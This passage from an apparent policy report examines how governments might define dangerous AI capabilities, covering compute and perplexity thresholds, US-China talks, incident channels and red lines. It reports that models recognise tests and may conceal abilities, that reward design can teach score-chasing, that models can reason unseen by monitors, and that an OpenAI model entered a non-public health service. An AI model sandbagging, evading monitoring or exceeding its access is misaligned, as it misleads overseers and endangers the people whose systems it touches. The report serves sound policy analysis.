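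None of the four groups appears to have put AI models on its list. The EU's September 2026 update includes advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, which governments can describe by performance and stop at a border. A proposal to list models at Wassenaar would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia, and they would first have to decide whether to define the models by training computation, as the United States did in 2025, or by a test they all accept.

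### What the lists have changed, and who objects

The lists have changed national law. By Moussouris's account, 40 of the 41 countries then in Wassenaar put the intrusion software control into their regulations, even though it was badly drafted and no treaty required it. Governments have also found new uses for the lists. SIPRI's review of 2022 describes how the United States, the EU and others drew partly on them when restricting trade with Russia. Russia had approved many of the entries they used, which may make governments warier of agreeing to shared definitions.

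It is harder to show that the lists stopped anyone from building weapons. The strongest example is Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement. Argentina gave it up in the early 1990s and joined the MTCR in 1993. The group had made parts harder to buy, but Argentina was also short of money and under strong American pressure, so the controls were not the only reason it stopped. North Korea, Iran and Pakistan all built missiles with ranges far above the 300-kilometre limit.

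Members have also gone ahead with deals that others opposed. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan. The group's guidelines require buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear work, which Pakistan does not. China argued that an older agreement covered the reactors. Other members disagreed but could do little about it.

Countries outside the groups have long called them cartels, in which rich suppliers decide among themselves what poorer countries may buy. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution against undue restrictions on peaceful technology, though most Western countries opposed it. The word "cartel" is partly fair, because the members are mostly the sellers, they meet in private, and the buyers have no vote. But a commercial cartel restricts supply to raise prices, while these governments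 approve most licence applications and lose sales when they refuse one.

India's history suggests that much of the grievance against export control groups was about exclusion. For decades India condemned the groups as discriminatory. It then brought its own export lists into line with theirs and joined the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. It is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group because China and other members have blocked it.

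## Why is an AI capability harder to define than a chemical or a quantity of plutonium?

An AI capability is harder to define because the same model can do more or less depending on how people use it. Two chemists who analyse the same sample will find the same nerve agent, and eight kilograms of plutonium weigh the same whoever weighs them. Testers who give a model more attempts, better tools or a different comparison group will get different results, all of which may be correct. Developers also release stronger models every month or two, so a test can lose its value soon after governments agree on it.

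### Results depend on effort

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 2 per cent of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 87 per cent in a hundred (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A laboratory that stops after ten attempts will see no success in 82 per cent of cases. It may then report that the model cannot do the task, even though a criminal who makes a hundred attempts will usually succeed.

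The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program can fail 99 times without anybody noticing, but someone attacking a well-defended network may set off an alarm on the first attempt, so the success rate of a single attempt is a better guide there. Allowing many attempts also hides differences between models. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts is ten times as reliable as one that succeeds in 2 per cent, but over a hundred attempts their chances of succeeding at least once are nearly 100 per cent and 87 per cent.

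The limits on text and time for each attempt also affect the result, though less predictably. In the testing network's third exercise, doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference. Time mattered much more in the Zero Energy test. If Government A's invented definition had set a limit of 40 hours instead of 48, at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs would have finished in time, and the model would have missed the threshold of half.

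Governments could deal with this by setting a limit on the cost of a success. A model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts needs 50 attempts on average, so at $20 an attempt a success costs about $1,000. Using that figure, they can fairly compare a cheap model that seldom succeeds with an expensive one that often does. The measure is less useful when a model never succeeds in the test. After 100 straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, in which case a success would cost less than $700 at the same price per attempt.

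### Tests that models outgrow

When researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent and that GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. Because around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, no model can score much above 93 by answering correctly, and companies have largely stopped reporting the result. Researchers call such a test saturated, meaning it can no longer show which of two strong models is better, or whether a new one is far more capable than the last.

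Tests of dangerous capabilities also saturate. After two models had beaten Zero Energy, a third could not score any higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR similarly warned, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' ability to do AI research is getting harder to measure.

One remedy is to combine many tests into a single scale, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch uses a method called item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty, finding the values that best fit all the known scores. A model that gets nearly everything right on the easy tests can still be placed by its results on the hard ones, and the scale can keep growing as long as somebody adds harder tests. But the index measures general ability, so two models with the same score could perform very differently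 on questions about viruses.

### What to test, and what to compare it with

People use a model as part of a larger system, with software tools and sometimes other models. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores of 179.4 for its Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its own version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Part of the three-point gap may therefore come from this difference in configuration.

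The usual answer is to test each model with the best tools available, but those tools improve after the test. An unchanged model that stayed below a threshold in January could cross it in June because someone had written better software to run it. Governments would have to retest models that are already in use.

Uplift raises a similar problem with the comparison group. The Frontier Model Forum suggests having novices work through a simulated biological attack with and without a model, but the result depends on what the people without the model may use instead. Anthropic's index gives an idea of how fast that baseline changes, with Fable 5.2 scoring 52 points above GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but less than five points above Fable 5.1.

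OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by fixing their baselines at 2021 and 2023, but before long nearly every new model will show large uplift over those baselines, and researchers will struggle to find volunteers who still work the way people did in 2021. A fixed baseline helps a government track the overall danger. To decide whether to allow a particular release, the government would also need to know how much that model adds to the ones people already have.

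### Secret tests and models that recognise them

Unlike chemists, whose methods stay accurate after publication, AI testers often can't publish their tests. Developers may train on the published questions, by accident or on purpose, which would make the results less accurate, and a detailed test of weapon-making skills could itself teach someone to make a weapon.

When tests are secret, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. hugobowne's *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's testing, explains that the company's version of the index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Other laboratories therefore have to trust Anthropic when it gives its strongest unreleased model a score of 186.3. Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, would partly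 solve this problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to them. These evaluators can run the secret tests themselves and publish the findings, although readers then have to trust the evaluators.

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a new Anthropic model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. A model that suspects a test could behave better than usual or conceal what it can do.

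This casts more doubt on some results than on others. A model that breaks into a network can do so whether or not it detected the test, but a failure or good behaviour is weaker evidence. Testers can make their tests more realistic and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, though this only helps if the written reasoning includes the factors that actually affect the model's behaviour.

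### Why computing power looks like the easy answer

A compute threshold avoids nearly all of these problems. Developers can count the operations in a training run without skilled testers or secret questions, and the model cannot influence the count. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models their frontier AI laws cover.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation.

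Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. Its illustration assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they do, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would therefore make up for about two years of progress, and in the meantime the law would cover more models that are not dangerous.

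The other weakness comes from post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned from a huge body of text in pretraining. Most of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, so for 18 months nearly all of its progress came from post-training. A regulator who counted only pretraining computation would have rated GPT-4o, o1 and o3 the same, although they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index.

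Counting post-training as well does not fix the threshold, because McCandlish's figure already includes it, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out. The post is pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models may soon need only clusters that nobody monitors. In a reply, a user called Vladimir_Nesov cautions that McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶. He also roughly estimates that even the newest methods would still need about that much to match Fable 5. The threshold may therefore still catch the most dangerous models of 2026, but it will miss equally dangerous models a year or two later.

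### OpenAI's proposal: limits on perplexity

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026).

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. If a text has four tokens and the model gives the tokens that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The product is then 1/64, and the perplexity is about 2.8. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or pretraining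 loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 1.04 for the better one.

OpenAI measured its models on its own source code, which outsiders have not seen. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki linked a value of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expected further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

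Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not train a model past a limit until the developer's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they wanted laboratories to agree on evolving limits and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

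Perplexity has advantages over the tests described so far. It sums up broad ability in one number and saturates much more slowly than an exam. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which may warn them of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

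Log-perplexity is now falling faster, however. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have needed nearly a year and a half to get from 0.732 to a limit of 0.70 at the earlier pace, but would need only about 11 weeks at the recent one.

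### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure and responded with Anthropic's own figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The table gives some of the figures, as reported by 机器之心. A lower loss is better, and a higher index score means a more capable model.

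| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
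| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan first objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss therefore gives what Kaplan calls "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

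The 2026 figures fit Pachocki's idea better, since Anthropic's loss and index scores mostly improved together that year. But a limit of 0.24 on Anthropic's scale would still have stopped the August internal model and allowed Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress if developers could still improve their models in other ways. Ivanov used data from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a line that predicts a model's Epoch score from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models as a whole improved by 13.3. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on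 perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a substantial slowdown, but the true effect could be smaller, because companies under such a limit would probably put more effort into post-training than the developers of those 19 models did.

The second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. For instance, they could change how they finish pretraining, or train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, and still end up with an equally good product. This would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie to its auditors. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, which makes the model's perplexity infinite,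 yet the model could be extremely capable.

Honest developers would also get numbers that nobody could compare. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 and Fable 5.2's 0.237 come from different texts and use different units, so they can't show which model predicts better. Models also split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the score. This part of the problem looks solvable. Ivanov adjusted for the differences in tokens, used only text written after the models had finished training, and got much the same result with code, web pages and other material. That consistency also partly addresses the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that OpenAI's curve got its shape from being tested on code. A common limit would require somebody to keep supplying new text and measure every developer's models on it.

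Kaplan's third objection is about safety. A company that could not improve its pretraining might use a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In an automated audit of four Claude models from the same generation, the average score for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developers did not intend, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

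Kaplan concedes that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has a contrary worry, having found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Nobody has yet shown which of the two risks is greater.

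Instead of a single limit, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published some figures on that speedup in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The two companies' positions are closer than the debate suggests, because Pachocki's limits were also meant to include "other measurements". Anthropic says it has talked with OpenAI about pacing, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

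Loss and index scores both measure general ability, which limits their use to governments in a way that neither company discusses at length. The scores could help governments decide when to look more closely at a model, but a government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would still need a test for each.

### What the obstacles mean for drafting

Drafters can allow for measurement error by writing a range instead of a single number. If a model's true success rate is 50 per cent, a test of one hundred runs will give a result between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Governments that wanted a 50 per cent threshold could treat any score above 60 as over the threshold and any score below 40 as under it, and refer the scores in between to a panel of experts.

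The definition would also have to name the test conditions, including the year of the baseline used to measure uplift. Attackers will not keep to those conditions, so a sensible clause would also count successes under other realistic conditions. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a real break-in because it took 50 hours when the test allowed 48.

Where a test score can mislead, experts have to read the logs and decide whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, because the testers were clumsy or because it recognised the test. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar task in defining which uses of computing power improve AI. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would largely agree on and that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work, and they preferred false alarms to missed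 cases. That preference makes sense when crossing a capability threshold leads only to a notification or a meeting. If it led to a ban, each false alarm would block a developer's product, and experts would need stronger evidence.

Finally, a threshold needs an expiry date. The chemical schedules went unchanged for more than 22 years, but AI models may saturate a test within a year. Governments could agree to review each threshold every 12 months, but they would have to decide in advance what happens if a review fails. If the threshold simply lapsed, any government that wanted no limit could get its way by refusing to renew it. Keeping the old threshold in force until a replacement is ready would cause more false alarms but give every government a reason to negotiate.

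## Can rival governments accept the same definitions?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but by mid-November 2026 they had not said publicly what counts as an incident, let alone a dangerous capability. Scientists from both countries went further in 2024, when they signed a common list of red lines. The scientists gave up little by signing, but a government that accepts a definition may have to restrict its own companies or show a rival what it knows.

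### What a government risks

Suppose the United States and China agree that developers must add safeguards to any model that takes over a company's network in half of all attempts. If American models reach that level six months before Chinese ones, the rule restricts only American companies until their Chinese competitors catch up. The government that is ahead therefore has a reason to want a high threshold, and its rival a low one.

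Whether America or China is ahead in AI depends partly on the measure. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a Stanford University index in which the best American and Chinese chatbots were 39 points apart on a ranking based on users' votes. With that gap, users would prefer the American one about 55 per cent of the time. On a test of hacking, the gap could be much wider or narrower.

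American officials also see their lead in AI as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anyone who shares that view would expect a threshold that slows American developers to make the country less safe.

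Governments may also have to reveal secrets. To negotiate a test for, say, skill at designing pathogens, officials have to show roughly what they can measure, and the other side can infer what they can't. An incident report reveals even more, because it shows a rival that some model was capable of causing the incident. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see this as a reason to talk, since talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can expect the same benefit, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

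### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start them. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country had proposed giving that decision to a machine, and no capability test is needed to establish whether a person gave an order. But the leaders did not define "control". A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning would still formally be in control, even if he had no time to question it.

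The talks resumed under Donald Trump. He and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September round as the first on AI under Trump. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that round on 21 September, three days before Xi arrived at the White House.

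Trump posted before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The leaders ended the summit without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Each government instead published its own summary of what they had settled. The two summaries, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), have similar but not identical wording.

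| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next round by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
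| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans are involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always remains under human control; no mention of military decisions |

The two governments used different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese summary kept "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but Trump uses it for AI in general, so the two summaries probably cover the same systems. A literal reader could still argue that a mistake by an ordinary chatbot is not an "SI incident".

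On 10 November, Bessent said that in the next stage he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would be their first joint work on evaluation, but China's public summary did not mention it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed on a human role in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first version would cover a program that decides which truck to repair first, because that is a military decision but not a major military action.

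The official Chinese report of the meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but does not mention any agreement on military decisions. The report does not contradict Bessent, but the evidence for a shared position was stronger at Lima, where both governments had published the same commitment. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

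Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on the 24th, when the next round of the AI dialogue was still scheduled for November. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step, but one that helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

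### What counts as an incident

The United States and China have not published a shared definition of an AI incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that their public statements did not specify which incidents to report, who would staff the reporting channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without common criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack.

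Two events from 2026 show how much depends on the definition. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. In July, AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

The other event took place in the spring, when an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN report recounted by Huxiu. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report on the ship and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

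| Event | "A model acts outside its developer's control" | "Serious harm occurs" | "The other country could mistake it for a hostile act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health statistics | Yes | No, on OpenAI's account | Yes, if the system had been Chinese |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Arguable | Unlikely |
| Chinese cargo ship | No, a person was using the chatbot | No, the operation stopped in time | Yes |

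Only the third of these invented definitions covers the cargo ship case, in which American and Chinese forces came closest to a confrontation. A channel limited to models escaping control would not have covered it.

The definition also determines how often officials would have to use the channel. Huxiu cites a Stanford count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025 and a count by the British think tank CLTR of 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026 alone. If each country reported everything that CLTR counts, the channel would carry about ten alerts a day, and officials could miss an urgent one.

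*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, proposes that the November US-China AI dialogue first settle what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. Officials would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if a country fails to report one. It argues that the two countries cannot coordinate if they don't agree on what a major risk is. According to Huxiu, they also disagree about who decides, since China does not want the United States alone to set the reporting threshold.

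However, a channel can be useful before anyone has defined its purpose. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but had no common list of reasons to use it for eight years. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could start a nuclear war. An AI channel could start the same way if both sides staffed it and used it for obviously serious cases. But a nuclear detonation is unmistakable, whereas officials dealing with AI would often have to work out first whether anything serious had happened.

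### Red lines that scientists from both countries signed

The case for letting scientists agree first rests largely on the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers that began in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang from China. They agreed that no AI system should:

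- be capable of making copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly agree to this and take part
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the chemical or biological weapons treaties
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

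The signatories also wanted governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. In July 2025, participants in Shanghai called for verifiable red lines and a technical body through which national safety authorities could make their testing methods more consistent.

The list is more precise than anything the two governments have signed together. Only its line on power concerns what a system does rather than what it can do. The list suggests that Chinese and Western experts do not deeply disagree about which capabilities to worry about.

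But like the ministers in Seoul, the scientists did not set a level of ability, so experts could disagree about whether the models that took over the Zero Energy network have already crossed the cyber line.

Even a precise technical agreement can fail when governments use it to negotiate a treaty. In the summer of 1958, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. In seven weeks they agreed on a worldwide network with about 170 stations on land, which they expected to detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Within months, American scientists had new data showing that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had believed. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the question because they suspected a political motive. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under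 water, but not underground.

The scientists of 1958 still made agreement possible on everything that was easy to detect. They ran into difficulty because the other side mistook a change in the measurements for a change in policy. AI measurements would change every few months, so negotiators would need to agree from the start that new evidence could move a threshold.

### Are official positions moving apart?

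The think tank Brookings gave one answer in the title of a briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules that he thought could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

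Each country is also gathering partners. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, when asked about the agreement, objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming closed, exclusive circles. If such groups develop their own tests, companies and officials in each group will get used to its own, and changing them later will be expensive.

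AI100, a long-running Stanford project, gave the harshest verdict on the talks in its first report in five years, published on 10 November. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that AI100 found no progress in international talks on AI safety, partly because the United States and China both treat AI as a race they must win. AI100 thinks rules are possible only if those two countries cooperate, and it is pessimistic that they will. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a milder version of the point in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes strong joint action very difficult.

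The two governments have made some progress. They had no regular AI dialogue at the start of 2026, but by September they had agreed to one, together with an incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they also promised faster work on military crisis communications. The evidence of a widening gap mostly concerns chips, partners and whether global rules are desirable. Their official positions on the dangers of AI overlap considerably, both in concern and in scepticism. According to The News International, Trump called warnings that AI could threaten humanity a hoax, and Chinese officials dismissed them as fearmongering. Two governments that distrust such warnings may easily agree on a narrow definition of an incident without either pressing for a limit on what models can do.

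### Who may use a dangerous model

The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a government acting on its own view of danger. The worldwide shutdown that followed changed what other governments wanted from talks about dangerous models.

Mythos can find flaws in software, which makes it useful to both attackers and defenders. A bank or hospital that loses access cannot use it to find weaknesses that an attacker with a similar model might exploit. At the G7 summit a few days after the order, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give others access to advanced American models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen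 told the technology executives at the summit that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models.

The scheme would ease the problem for countries that Washington trusts, but they would depend on its continued approval. Bitter describes a growing consensus among the other G7 members that this dependence is a liability. Their leaders brought the heads of their own AI companies to the same working session. Bitter also points out that the G7's framework excludes China, which leaves open whether the framework can claim universal legitimacy.

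Countries that have no frontier developer and are not among the trusted partners have more to fear. Suppose governments agree that a model is dangerous once it can take over a company's network, and that developers may then supply it only to approved users. A bank in Nairobi might lose a tool that its competitors in London keep. Kenya might have helped write the test through the network of testing institutes, but it would have no say over who gets approved. Officials in such a country could reasonably see the threshold as a way to keep them out, even if every laboratory gave the model the same score.

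Excluded countries could be worse off without any threshold, though, because they couldn't show that a decision like the June order was inconsistent. A published definition would at least let them argue that their rivals' models had reached the same level.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the others promised in return to help them get it. An AI agreement could similarly pair each restriction with guaranteed access for defensive work, perhaps through a supervised service that searches a country's software for flaws without handing over the model. Governments have already accepted the general idea of sharing AI's benefits. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China and co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. But the resolution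 covers only civilian AI and doesn't guarantee access to any particular model.

### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how long governments can discuss a technology without agreeing on a definition. States first discussed these weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. They gave the work to a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017 and decides by consensus. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they did not define the weapons.

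The definitions on offer covered very different weapons.

| Proposed by | What makes a weapon autonomous |
|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention |
| China, 2018 | It is lethal, works without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations |
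| Chair of the expert group, 2024–25 | It can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks |

A drone might circle over a battlefield, recognise an enemy radar by its signal and dive on it, but allow its operator to recall it until the last moment. It would be autonomous under every definition in the table except China's, which excludes weapons that an operator can stop. Few armies would want a weapon that met all of China's conditions, since they could neither control nor predict it. In the same year, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Under China's definition, the ban would have exempted nearly every weapon that armies were developing.

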